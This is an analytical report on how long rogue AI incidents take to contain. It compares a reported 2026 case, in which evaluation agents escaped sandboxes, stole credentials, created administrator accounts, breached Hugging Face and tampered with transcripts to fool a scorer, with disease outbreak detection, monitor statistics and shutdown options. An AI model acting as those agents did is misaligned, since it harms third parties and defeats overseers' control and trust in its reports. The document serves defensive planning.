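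The agents had meanwhile turned back to OpenAI's internal network. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. Gruetzemacher's warning about dormant copies of an AI system applies here in a milder form, since what the earlier agents left behind was enough to help new ones.

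At 12:03 that day, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity related to the package server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of one of the underlying machines and created a new administrator account. Responders deleted the account at 00:55 the next morning, about eight hours after its creation.

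The alert had nothing to do with Hugging Face, and at first nobody saw a link. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its investigation. The date of that finding is not known, but if Hugging Face already had the name on 17 July, the two companies were in contact for three days while they had the evidence to connect their cases.

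Containment on OpenAI's side came in stages:

- On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, blocked ExploitGym from running and, initially, cut off all outgoing network access from the research sandboxes.
- By 23 July they had reportedly shut down all work involving the family of research models.
- On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, and of models derived from it.
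- On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which it had overlooked until then.

The most reasonable date for containment is 20 July, because that is when the agents lost the ability to leave the sandboxes. If the version found on 29 July had still been able to reach other systems, containment would have come nine days later. OpenAI does not report any harm from that version.

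OpenAI already had tools that might have detected the attack sooner. In its products for customers, it can use a second model to review an agent's risky actions before they go ahead, but it did not use this reviewer during the evaluations. OpenAI later tested the reviewer on records of the July attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The test was preliminary, and OpenAI already knew the details of the attack when it ran it.

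### The delays compared

The table shows the delays for each organisation. It lists OpenAI twice because its containment on 5 July failed and the count restarted. It also includes two smaller victims whose systems or accounts the agents used to reach other targets.

| Organisation | Onset | Detection | Containment | Public disclosure | Onset to containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May to July | 26 May, 18:24 | About 26 May, by one team; alerts on 27 June and 5 July | 5 July | August | 40 days |
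| OpenAI, July | 8 July, 00:06 | 19 July, 12:03 | 20 July; last model version shut down on 29 July | 21 July | 12 to 13 days |
| Hugging Face | 11 July, 04:38 | Unknown, probably 13 July | 13 July, by 14:14 | 16 July | At most 2.4 days |
| Customer of Modal | 9 July, 04:01 or 08:30 | Unknown | 13 July, hour unknown | By 29 July | About 4 days |
| User of an unnamed storage service | 9 July, 18:59 | By 20 July, by OpenAI | Unknown; no reported use after 13 July | August, without the name | Unknown |

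Modal's customer has two onset times because the accounts disagree. Hugging Face's timeline has the agents running commands there at 04:01, and OpenAI's first confirmed case is at 08:30. Modal's own systems were not compromised, as Hugging Face clarified in a correction that Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July. The customer may never have noticed the agents. Hugging Face, not the customer, contacted Modal on 13 July to have the agents locked out.

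OpenAI took about five times as long as Hugging Face to contain the July attack. Its detection delay of eleven and a half days was still slightly shorter than the 14-day median for human intruders. Neither company was slow by the standards of ordinary break-ins, but the agents took over several clusters within about a day of stealing the first secrets.

OpenAI also had a better chance than Hugging Face to prevent harm. The agents returned to the internet on 8 July and first stole secrets from Hugging Face 76 hours later. If OpenAI had noticed and stopped the runs in that time, Hugging Face would have lost nothing. Hugging Face had no such warning period, because its part of the attack began with the theft.

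Both companies dealt with much of this at weekends. The intrusion into Hugging Face began on a Saturday, and OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a Saturday or Sunday. With so few cases, the timing could easily be chance, but agents keep running at weekends, when most security staff are off work.

### How far to trust these times

The figures for OpenAI's delays come from OpenAI itself. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand full transcripts of the agents' work, but their investigation covered only the period up to 13 July and excluded the company's response, so they cannot confirm when OpenAI's staff first understood what was happening. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. Hugging Face's account also had no independent forensic check when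 noze reviewed it.

This attack was hard to date, even with the operator's own records. The transcripts did not give times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct them. The agents had also tampered with about 7% of the transcripts, changing the command or result shown in at least one entry. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its own monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the altered entries in the transcripts it supplied.

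The only tampering the investigators found was small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer. The agents made little effort to hide from people. They crashed a server, set off several alerts and left tens of thousands of messages where staff could read them. The delays in the table therefore apply to a noisy attacker, and one that tried to avoid human attention might have lasted longer.

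They also come from a single chain of events at one operator. As of late July, OpenAI had found no other activity by its agents as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. But Wijk and colleagues mention incidents in which other companies' agents also improvised message boards, so the behaviour is not unique to OpenAI's models. How quickly another operator would notice and stop it depends on that company's monitoring and on whether the person who sees the first sign has the authority to stop the run.

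## How long outbreaks of disease go unnoticed

The attack on Hugging Face is a single case. Disease outbreaks offer many more examples of harm that grows by doubling, and epidemiologists have studied how long outbreaks go unnoticed and how much harm earlier action might have prevented.

The first patients in an outbreak often have a fever or a cough that a doctor would reasonably put down to something common, just as a technician might blame missing records on a failing disk during an attack. By the time anyone recognises the disease, it may have been spreading for weeks, and the response starts when the outbreak is already large.

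### From first infection to first warning

On 31 December 2019, the World Health Organization's regional office learned of a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2020, *Effects of Proactive Social Distancing on COVID-19 Outbreaks in 58 Cities, China*). Nobody observed the first infection with SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, so researchers have had to estimate when it happened.

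Pekar, Worobey and colleagues (2021), in *Timing the SARS-CoV-2 index case in Hubei province*, compared 583 virus genomes collected in China up to April 2020. Mutations build up at a fairly steady rate, so they could use the differences to date the genomes' most recent common ancestor to around 9 December 2019. But newspapers had reported cases, diagnosed in hindsight, from as early as 17 November, so the first infection must have come before that ancestor, and the earliest branches of the virus's family tree must have died out. They simulated 1,000 epidemics, each starting from one person, to see how long the gap between the first infection and the common ancestor could be. They kept only the simulations in which someone was past the symptomless stage by the date of the first documented case. If the reported 17 November case is real, the estimated date of the first infection is around 4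 November. If the first real case was the one on 1 December, the estimate moves to 17 November.

*Using early detection data to estimate the date of emergence* (Jijón, Czuppon and colleagues, 2024) estimates the start of the outbreak at 28 November, with a range from 2 November to 9 December, based on the dates of 3,072 early cases instead of genomes. It also reports that Pekar's group later revised its estimate to between late October and early December.

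The Ebola epidemic in West Africa took longer to detect. It began in Guinea in December 2013, but health officials did not identify the disease until March 2014. The early symptoms of Ebola are similar to those of malaria, which is common there.

| Estimated start | First official warning | Lag | Doublings in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS-CoV-2, 4 November 2019 | 31 December 2019 | 57 days | 14 |
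| SARS-CoV-2, 17 November 2019 | 31 December 2019 | 44 days | 11 |
| SARS-CoV-2, 28 November 2019 | 31 December 2019 | 33 days | 8 |
| Ebola, December 2013 | March 2014 | About 3 months | 3 to 6 |

The SARS-CoV-2 rows use a doubling time of 4.1 days, the median in Pekar and colleagues' simulations. The Ebola row uses an assumed doubling time of two to four weeks. Ebola went unnoticed for longer but probably doubled fewer times, so the number of days before detection is a poor guide to how much an outbreak has grown.

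Counting doublings can overestimate the size of an outbreak. Fourteen doublings from a single infection would give about 16,000 infections, yet Pekar and colleagues cite an estimate of only about 1,000 people infected in Wuhan at the start of 2020. Growth was slow and erratic at first. In their reconstruction, the median number infected was four on 17 November and nine on 1 December, and most of the growth to 1,000 came in December.

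Raising the alarm a month sooner would have required identifying one of about nine infected people in a city of some 11 million. In the simulations, hospital admissions did not rise until mid to late December, and about 70% of introductions died out without intervention, typically after a single infection. A system sensitive enough to catch nine cases would therefore also have raised alarms about many outbreaks that were about to end on their own.

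The delay after the warning was shorter, but more infections occurred during it. Wuhan went into lockdown on 23 January 2020, 23 days after the notice to the World Health Organization. At 4.1 days per doubling, infections would have grown about 50-fold in that time. Jijón and colleagues put the total at about 63,400 by around 19 January, of which health authorities had recorded about 5%. If this figure and the estimate of 1,000 at New Year are roughly right, some 98% of the infections up to that point came after the first official warning. Acting a week sooner at that stage would not have required better surveillance.

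### The 7-1-7 target

In 2021 public health researchers proposed a target for the early stages of an outbreak, known as 7-1-7. Health workers should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence and notify the responsible authority within one day of detection. Within seven days of notification, responders should complete seven early actions:

- starting an investigation
- analysing the spread and making a first assessment of the risk
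- confirming the cause in a laboratory
- starting treatment and infection control in health facilities
- starting countermeasures in the community
- informing the public
- setting up coordination.

These 15 days end when the response is fully under way, although the outbreak may continue for months before it is contained. For a disease that is new to an area, they start when the first patient develops symptoms, which leaves out the incubation period. For a disease that is always present, they start when cases rise above a set level.

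*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) reviews 41 public health events from 2018 to 2022 in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Most were outbreaks of human disease, and a few were animal outbreaks or chemical poisonings. Another evaluation, *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, covers 1,435 events in Thailand from January 2024 to June 2025.

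| Part of the target | Five countries: share met (median delay) | Thailand: share met (median delay) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection within 7 days | 54% (6 days) | 85% (0 days) |
| Notification within 1 day | 71% (0 days) | 73% (0 days) |
| Early response within 7 days | 49% (8 days) | 83% (2 days) |
| All three | 27% | 50% |

Some delays were much longer than the medians. In the five countries, the longest detection delay was 157 days and the longest early response took 72 days.

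Thailand's results show that a response with several steps can often miss its overall target even when each step is usually on time. Each of the three steps was on time in 73% to 85% of events, but all three were on time in only half. That is close to the share expected if delays at the three steps were independent (0.85 × 0.73 × 0.83 = 0.52).

The most common obstacle to detection in the five countries, accounting for 12 of 41, was that health workers did not suspect the disease. Notification most often failed because the people who noticed the problem did not tell the right authority. The response most often stalled for lack of money or other resources. In 80% of events someone took a first action within a day of notification, but completing all seven actions took much longer. Bochner and colleagues cite Nigeria as a case where money made a clear difference. After the country set up a fund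 for early investigations, the median time to respond fell from six days to two.

Knowing that a disease is dangerous speeds up the response to it but does not make the first cases easier to notice. In the five countries, responders completed the early actions on time in 9 of 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fever, a group of severe diseases that includes Lassa fever, but in only 1 of 10 outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases such as measles. In Thailand, responders acted on time in 99% of events involving dangerous communicable diseases, but they had detected only 71% of those events on time, a lower share than for events in general.

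Officials in the five countries chose the events themselves and judged their own performance, so the percentages may overstate that performance and may not apply elsewhere. The target reasonably assumes that speed reduces harm, but Bochner and colleagues left it to future research to check whether outbreaks that met the target caused less illness and death.

In theory, meeting the target could have greatly limited the outbreak in Wuhan. If the first infection was on 4 November and the patient fell ill about six days later, doctors would have had to detect the outbreak by 17 November. The early response would have been complete by 25 November, and fewer than ten people would have been infected. But with so few patients and no unusual number in hospital, it is hard to see how any doctor could have detected the outbreak by 17 November.

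### What earlier action might have saved

Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, simulated the epidemic in 340 Chinese cities. Their model divided each city's population into people who could still catch the virus, people incubating it, people who could pass it on, and people who had recovered or gone into isolation. Location data from smartphones showed how much people travelled between cities and how far they cut their contacts. The model gave about 114,000 cases by 29 February 2020 with the measures China took, and 67 times as many without any measures. Lai and colleagues then simulated starting the measures earlier and later.

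Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, ran a similar analysis for 3,142 US counties. They used reported cases and deaths to estimate how quickly the virus spread in each area from 15 March, when control measures were taking hold. They then simulated the epidemic with the same falls in transmission happening one or two weeks earlier. The US figures below come from the preliminary version of their study.

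| Start of the same measures | China: cases by 29 February 2020 | US: reported deaths by 3 May 2020 | New York area: reported deaths by 3 May 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week earlier | 66% fewer | 54% fewer | 86% fewer |
| 2 weeks earlier | 86% fewer | 89% fewer | 98% fewer |
| 3 weeks earlier | 95% fewer | – | – |

In one model, starting control measures in China one, two or three weeks later would have multiplied cases by about 3, 7 or 18. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, a review, describes a model for Germany in which changing the timing of social distancing by five days changed total cases at least threefold.

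Each extra week of warning prevents fewer cases than the one before. In China, a first extra week would have prevented about 75,000 cases, a second a further 23,000 and a third about 10,000. Because most of the harm comes in the last few doublings in cases, a modestly earlier warning provides most of the benefit.

These simulations are weaker evidence than their precision suggests. Simple exponential growth with a doubling time of 4.4 to 5 days would give all six of the multiples for China, earlier and later. The model adds detail about which cities the virus would have reached, but its results on timing follow almost entirely from the growth rate used as an input.

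A more serious weakness is the assumption that earlier measures would have worked just as well. If Wuhan's lockdown had begun a week earlier, on 16 January, it would have come four days before the first public statement that the virus was spreading from person to person. Officials would have had to close a city of 11 million without that knowledge, and residents might not have cooperated. Pei and colleagues accept that people may comply less before they see the danger. Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, a review of their preliminary version, also criticises the study for treating all control measures as a single package, which makes it hard to tell which needed to come sooner.

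Comparing places that actually acted at different times avoids part of this problem. Du and colleagues compared 58 Chinese cities and found that each day's delay in introducing social distancing postponed containment by 2.4 days, with a plausible range of about one to four. This may be because a larger outbreak takes longer to shrink. If so, an hour lost early in an attack could add more than an hour to T. However, the range is wide, and cities that acted early may have differed in other ways.

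*Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* reports a much smaller effect. Later orders were associated with a delay of only about one day in the peak of cases and deaths, although regions that acted very late took clearly longer to reach their peaks. This result does not contradict the simulations, because the date of a peak does not indicate its height. But it suggests that the benefit of acting early may depend on passing some threshold, rather than being the same for every day saved.

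Finding and isolating patients sooner also slows an outbreak, much as blacklisting infected machines slows a worm. In China, the average time from first symptoms to laboratory confirmation fell from 12 days to three by early February. Lai and colleagues estimate that finding and isolating patients early prevented more infections than reducing contacts across the whole population. Faster detection can therefore reduce the growth rate g as well as T.

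Reporting delays can also hide a second outbreak. Pei and colleagues simulated what would happen if US counties relaxed their measures in May 2020. Reported cases kept falling for almost two weeks, because an average of nine days passed between a person becoming contagious and being counted. Restoring the measures after three weeks instead of two led to about 32,000 more simulated deaths by 1 July.

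### Earlier warning from sequencing

Doctors can only report a disease they suspect. Metagenomic sequencing avoids this limit by reading the genetic material of everything in a sample, including viruses nobody has seen before. Sewage is a convenient sample because it comes from a whole population, including people who never see a doctor.

The sensitivity of sewage monitoring depends largely on how much genetic material a laboratory reads. If one in every billion fragments in a city's sewage comes from a new virus, the laboratory has to read about 100 billion fragments to find 100 from the virus. The virus's share rises as more people catch it, so a laboratory that reads more fragments can find it when fewer people are infected.

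In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (revised 2025), Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated the cost of early detection by combining sewage data with estimates of how many people were infected at the time. They counted a virus as detected once a laboratory had read 100 fragments of it. Detecting a virus like SARS-CoV-2 by the time 1% of the population had caught it would cost between $144,000 and $11.8 million a year at one monitoring site, depending on which of three earlier studies' results the site matched. Detecting it at 0.01% would cost from $2 million to more than $1 billion a year.

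Going from 1% to 0.01% gains 6.6 doublings of warning, or about 27 days at the early growth rate of SARS-CoV-2. That extra warning would cost a site about $1.8 million a year at the low end of these estimates.

Sequencing might still not have detected the outbreak in Wuhan before doctors did. The estimated 1,000 people infected at New Year were about 0.01% of the city's population, so even the more sensitive system would have raised the alarm at about the time the actual warning came, unless it monitored the district where the first cases were concentrated. A system that needed 1% of the population to be infected would have been about a month late. Sequencing would help more with an infection that, like HIV, spreads for a long time before making people seriously ill.

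Laboratories can cut the cost by using chemical probes that pick out the genetic material of chosen viruses. Grimm and colleagues estimated that this would lower the cost of detection at 0.01% to between $69,000 and $287,000 a year. But the probes target known viruses and may make a laboratory less likely to find an unexpected one.

Sequencing networks have since grown. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* describes one called CASPER, which had collected 1,206 samples by December 2025 from 27 sites serving 13 million people. It reads about a billion pairs of fragments per sample. If CASPER's methods were as sensitive as those of the two better studies in Grimm and colleagues' analysis, weekly samples sequenced at that depth would detect a virus like SARS-CoV-2 once roughly 0.4% to 1.7% of people had caught it. The share of people infected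 in Wuhan probably passed 0.4% shortly before the city's lockdown.

Samples taken directly from people contain much less unrelated material, but each covers only one person. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio (2025) reported collecting 400 to 800 nasal swabs a week. If the people swabbed were a random sample, 800 swabs would have a 95% chance of including at least one infected person once 0.37% of the population was infected. With 400 swabs, 0.75% of the population would have to be infected for the same chance. Both percentages are optimistic, because one infected swab might not be enough to raise the alarm.

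It is still uncertain how well wastewater surveillance detects outbreaks in practice. *Wastewater Surveillance as an Event Detection System* (Link, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) points out that most evaluations check how closely sewage readings follow or predict case numbers. A system can do well on that measure and still fail to detect the start of an outbreak in time.

### Where the comparison fails

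The most obvious difference is speed. In the 15 days that the 7-1-7 target allows, SARS-CoV-2 would have grown about 13-fold at its early rate. The Slammer worm grew that much in 31 seconds, and the group of agents on OpenAI's message board in under two hours. Someone who read an alert and phoned a colleague could have been in time to stop the agents, but not the worm. As in an epidemic, each extra doubling adds to the damage, but a deadline that suits a disease would be far too long for the worm or the agents.

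A virus can mutate in ways that help it spread, but it cannot learn that officials have closed one route and look for another, as OpenAI's agents did when they rebuilt their message board. The simulations of earlier action assume that a measure keeps working once it is in place, which is a riskier assumption against an AI system.

A rogue AI could also cause a real outbreak, for example by helping to release a pathogen. Data on natural outbreaks would then understate the risk, because the pathogen could be introduced many times. In Pekar and colleagues' simulations, a single introduction of SARS-CoV-2 died out about 70% of the time. At that rate, the chance that ten separate introductions would all die out is only about 3%.

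Even after responders switched off the AI, infections would keep doubling until health authorities brought the outbreak under control. The residual harm, R, could therefore be much larger than all the damage done while the AI was running. Unless responders caught the AI before the pathogen's release, the total damage would depend mostly on how soon doctors noticed the disease.

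## From first signal to shutdown: the steps of a response

The four delays that make up the time to containment, T, have different causes. Detection depends on how much evidence the attacker's actions provide, recognition and decision depend mostly on people, and execution depends on how far the attack has spread. A measure that shortens one delay may not shorten the others.

### Detection takes a number of actions

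Every monitor has to balance speed against false alarms. For example, a program watching an AI agent might score each action by how much more likely it would be in an attack than in ordinary work, giving suspicious actions positive scores and reassuring ones negative scores. The program keeps a running total, resets it to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises the alarm when it reaches a threshold. With a low threshold, the alarm comes early in an attack, but a chance run of odd-looking actions will often set it off.

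Statisticians call this method CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that when false alarms are very rare, no other method has a meaningfully shorter worst-case delay, which is

delay ≈ ln(γ)/I observations

γ is the average number of observations between false alarms, and I is the average evidence per observation during an attack. If each score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, I is the average score of an attacker's action. A threshold of ln(γ) keeps false alarms at least γ observations apart on average. During an attack, the running total of scores rises towards that threshold by about I per action.

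If γ is 1,000,000 and I is 0.05, the delay is 13.8/0.05, or about 276 observations. An I of 0.05 is weak evidence, because a typical action is only about 5% more likely in an attack than in ordinary work. Accepting ten times as many false alarms would shorten the delay by only 46 observations, while doubling the evidence per action, perhaps by recording more about each one, would shorten it by 138.

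The formula counts actions, so a faster attacker reaches the threshold sooner, but people take about as long to decide whatever the attacker's speed. The table assumes that detection takes 276 actions and that responders then need two hours to decide what to do. The pace in the first row is invented. The paces in the other two rows come from the busiest period of the attack on Hugging Face and from Claude's request rate in the 2025 espionage campaign.

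| Attacker's pace | Time to detection | Actions during the two-hour decision | Decision's share of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 actions an hour | 13 h 48 min | 40 | 13% |
| 320 actions an hour | 52 min | 640 | 70% |
| 2 actions a second | 2 min 18 s | 14,400 | 98% |

Against the slowest attacker, better detection could save most of the delay. Against the fastest, even instant detection would save only about two minutes.

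A fast system also produces false alarms sooner. At one false alarm per million observations, a system taking two actions a second produces one in less than six days, while a system taking 320 actions an hour takes 130 days. Keeping false alarms 130 days apart in the faster system would raise the detection delay to 339 actions, which still take less than three minutes.

Monitoring many agents makes detection harder. If an operator runs 10,000 agents and scores each one separately, γ must be 10 billion for each agent to keep the total number of false alarms the same, and the delay rises to 461 actions per agent. But each agent in an attack may take fewer actions than that. The agents that attacked Hugging Face averaged about 25 recorded actions each. If each action gave only weak evidence, a monitor that scored each agent separately might never have raised the alarm, though one that pooled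 the actions of all the agents could have.

The formula also assumes that the monitor can recognize an attack. If it can't distinguish an attacker's actions from normal ones, I is zero and only a false alarm will reveal the attack. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic ran its automated monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time, 12 only some of the time, and 20 never. Repeated checks would help catch the 12 but not the 20. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so these results do not show how often its monitor would miss a real one.

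### Recognition: several explanations, several responses

Responders who don't know what is attacking them may have to choose between incompatible responses. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times with different groups, 50 people in all, including current and former US officials. Each group played the president's senior advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the first half of the exercise, nobody knew who was responsible.

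Participants thought that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States should then prepare for Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the United States would need a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, it would need to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time, so acting on the wrong explanation might have ruled out the right response.

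Participants therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was behind the attack. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and making plans to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Such measures let some containment begin before recognition, just as the logistics firm's technician disconnects her server before she knows the cause. Starting containment early shortens T even if the investigation takes just as long.

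Participants worried about the wider economic effects of emergency measures and asked for more analysis of these effects. They also leaned towards more drastic action when they were uncertain, because they feared further attacks.

In the second half of the exercise, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. RAND wrote that week into the scenario, so it is not an estimate of how long recognition would take. The discussion suggests that recognition could be delayed because most experts who could analyse an unfamiliar AI model work for private companies, and because the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information.

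### Decision: the cost of being wrong

A responder who suspects an attack can stop the system at once or investigate first. Suppose that the probability of a real attack is p and that two hours of investigation would settle the question. Stopping at once costs C if the alarm is false. Waiting costs L, the damage done in those two hours, if the attack is real. Responders would have to stop a real attack in either case, so the cost of stopping it does not affect the choice. Stopping at once is cheaper on average if

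pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(C + L)

Suppose a wrongful shutdown costs $100,000. If an attack does a steady $10,000 of damage an hour, L is $20,000, and stopping at once makes sense only if the responder is at least 83% sure the attack is real. If the damage rate starts at $10,000 an hour but doubles every 15 minutes, L is about $920,000, and being 10% sure is enough. Staff who have learned from slow intrusions to wait until they are fairly sure would wait far too long against the faster attack.

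The people deciding on a shutdown may wait even longer because of their own incentives. If they shut a system down wrongly, the harm is visible and it is obvious whom to blame, while the damage from waiting may look like the attacker's fault. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the run even though they had found agents using the package server in ways nobody had authorised.

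Nights and weekends can add more delay than the decision itself. If the only person with authority to stop a system works from nine to five, Monday to Friday, that person is away for 76% of the week. The average delay before they arrive is 15 hours for an alarm at a random time, and 64 hours for one just after five on Friday. Paying someone to be on call removes this delay only if that person is allowed to act without first reaching a manager.

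After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI made pausing the default when staff are unsure whether an alarm is real. According to Axios, an AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they can identify the alarm as false within 30 minutes. On 19 July, responders took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. Following this rule would have saved about five hours. An agent making two requests a second could still make 3,600 in the 30 minutes the rule allows.

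OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have left plenty of time for a 30-minute decision. But the claim is about an attack OpenAI had already studied, and the next one may look different.

### When an incident becomes an emergency

OpenAI can set rules for its own systems, but an attack that has spread to other organisations may need someone with wider authority. In 2025 Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in companies' published safety frameworks. They recommended that governments and developers agree on detection criteria, and that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly.

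Later frameworks propose levels of severity, but each bases them on something different. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. It lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals in new situations, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. Warning levels run from 0 to 5 according to how widely these indicators appear and how much harm results. At level 1 they appear only in research or controlled tests, and at level 3 several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern. Level 4 adds measurable harm, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work.

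This scale suits a danger that builds up over months, which is how Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge. It is less useful for deciding whether to stop a particular agent immediately, because a responder who waits for a consistent pattern across several incidents will not have stopped the first ones.

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, instead classifies events by severity (how many people they harm and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). The mildest events, called "deviation", cause less economic damage than the US government's threshold for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage but can still be contained, and "strict" loss of control means human extinction. Stix and colleagues worry that without such distinctions,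 some people will raise the alarm over minor events and others will stop taking the threat seriously.

However, responders may not know how persistent an attack is until they have tried to stop it. Early in an attack that doubles every hour, the damage may also be far too small to count as a national event. A government that waited for the damage to pass an economic threshold would therefore respond late to the attacks where delay adds the most damage. Stix and colleagues do call for wide-reaching emergency plans that are easy to put into effect, which could shorten the delay between recognition and action.

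Gruetzemacher defines his classes by the response an incident justifies. Class 0 covers measures that a developer can often take alone, up to closing a single facility. Class 1 covers wider restrictions on data centres, networks or robots. Class 2 covers the emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power, which needs authority from the highest political level.

Gruetzemacher also wants very strong evidence before anyone takes Class 2 measures, because a mistake could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. He accepts that such evidence may not arrive quickly, so he suggests that infrastructure operators may need standing instructions to shut down if nobody with authority can reach them. That would remove the delay of waiting for a decision during an attack, but a broken communications link could then cause a catastrophe when there was no attack.

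These scales classify the attack on Hugging Face differently. It began in a controlled evaluation, which fits level 1 of the warning scale, but it did measurable harm to outsiders, which fits level 4. In Stix and colleagues' terms, it was almost certainly only a deviation, and the two companies contained it with Class 0 measures. An official taught that "level 4" means an emergency and another taught that "deviation" means a nuisance could read the same reports and disagree about whether to act.

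### Execution: from one agent to the whole internet

An operator can act fastest on systems it controls. Axios reports that one product, the Agent Kill Switch from Salesforce's MuleSoft, lets an operator stop a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs for its work. MuleSoft says the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. An agent that has found other credentials, as OpenAI's agents did, would still have those until their owners revoked them.

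Closing a data centre stops everything running there, including agents nobody has identified, but it also interrupts every other customer's work. Gruetzemacher doubts that responders would often need to close just two or three. Once an attack has outgrown one data centre, he expects it to involve many coordinated agents or copies, so responders may have to go from closing one data centre to closing very many. The Center for a New American Security has proposed AI chips that work only with a valid licence. If the licence expired every day, a stolen chip would stop working within a day without anyone having to find it, unless the attacker could get around the mechanism.

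Shutting down machines that governments do not own would take more coordination. Participants in the RAND exercise rated the US government's ability to switch off robots, vehicles and industrial control systems as poor. The government would need help from the companies that make and run these machines, including some abroad. Some participants also wanted physical off switches built into the machines, because a compromised machine might not respond to a shutdown command sent over the network.

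If a rogue AI had already spread around the world, only extreme measures would reach all of it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines several that the United States might attempt at short notice. Three would disrupt the internet. The first is to disable the root servers of the domain name system, the directory that turns website names into numeric addresses. The second is to have the largest networks stop announcing the routes that traffic should take. The third is to disconnect undersea cables and exchange points, the buildings where networks meet. A fourth option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude to damage electronics with electromagnetic pulses.

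| Option | What it requires | When it works | What could keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the domain name system | Control of all 12 organisations that run the root servers, nine of them based in the US | Most lookups fail after about a day | An AI that uses numeric addresses or stored records |
| Withdraw internet routes | Nearly all the largest networks, most of them probably outside the US, acting together | Soon after they act, unless automatic systems restore the routes | An AI that sets up other routes |
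| Disconnect exchange points and cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Gradually, as crews disconnect each site | Traffic over private links and satellites |
| Electromagnetic pulses | About 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land | After each explosion, with gaps of unknown length between them | Shielded machines and restored backups |

None of these would be quick enough against an attack that doubles every hour. Stored copies of the internet's directory take a day to expire, and in that time such an attack would double 24 times if it did not run out of targets.

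Closing the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some groups of undersea cables could disrupt most traffic, and would take far less work than closing all of the more than 1,000 exchange points. But Vermeer does not expect even the full list to stop the internet entirely. The three internet measures would also leave the AI's existing copies in place, and responders would have to find them without the internet. A pulse attack could look like a nuclear first strike and provoke a real one.

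Vermeer also considers defensive AI programs. One type would spread through networks and use up computing power that the rogue AI needs, and another would find the rogue AI and delete it. Both are speculative, and responders could lose control of them too. Gruetzemacher would use them only to remove a rogue AI that responders had already contained, because they cut off its power and computing more slowly than a shutdown does.

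### Why copies elsewhere take so long to stop

Containment comes only when responders have stopped the last copy that can do harm, so T depends on the slowest case. Suppose that responders search for all copies in parallel and that the time to stop each one is random, with an exponential distribution and a mean of m. The average time until they stop the last of n copies is

m(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

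If m, the average time to stop one copy, is one hour, stopping all the copies takes an average of 2.9 hours for ten copies and 5.2 hours for 100. Most of the damage may end much sooner, because responders stop half the copies within about 42 minutes. A damage estimate based only on T, which runs until the last copy is stopped, would then overstate the harm from the last few copies.

The real delay could be longer because responders have limited staff and may have to deal with copies one after another. Each organisation with copies on its machines must also make its own decision, and a company in another country may have no legal duty to act on a stranger's warning. Even on its own computers, OpenAI overlooked one running version of its model for nine days after the agents lost network access.

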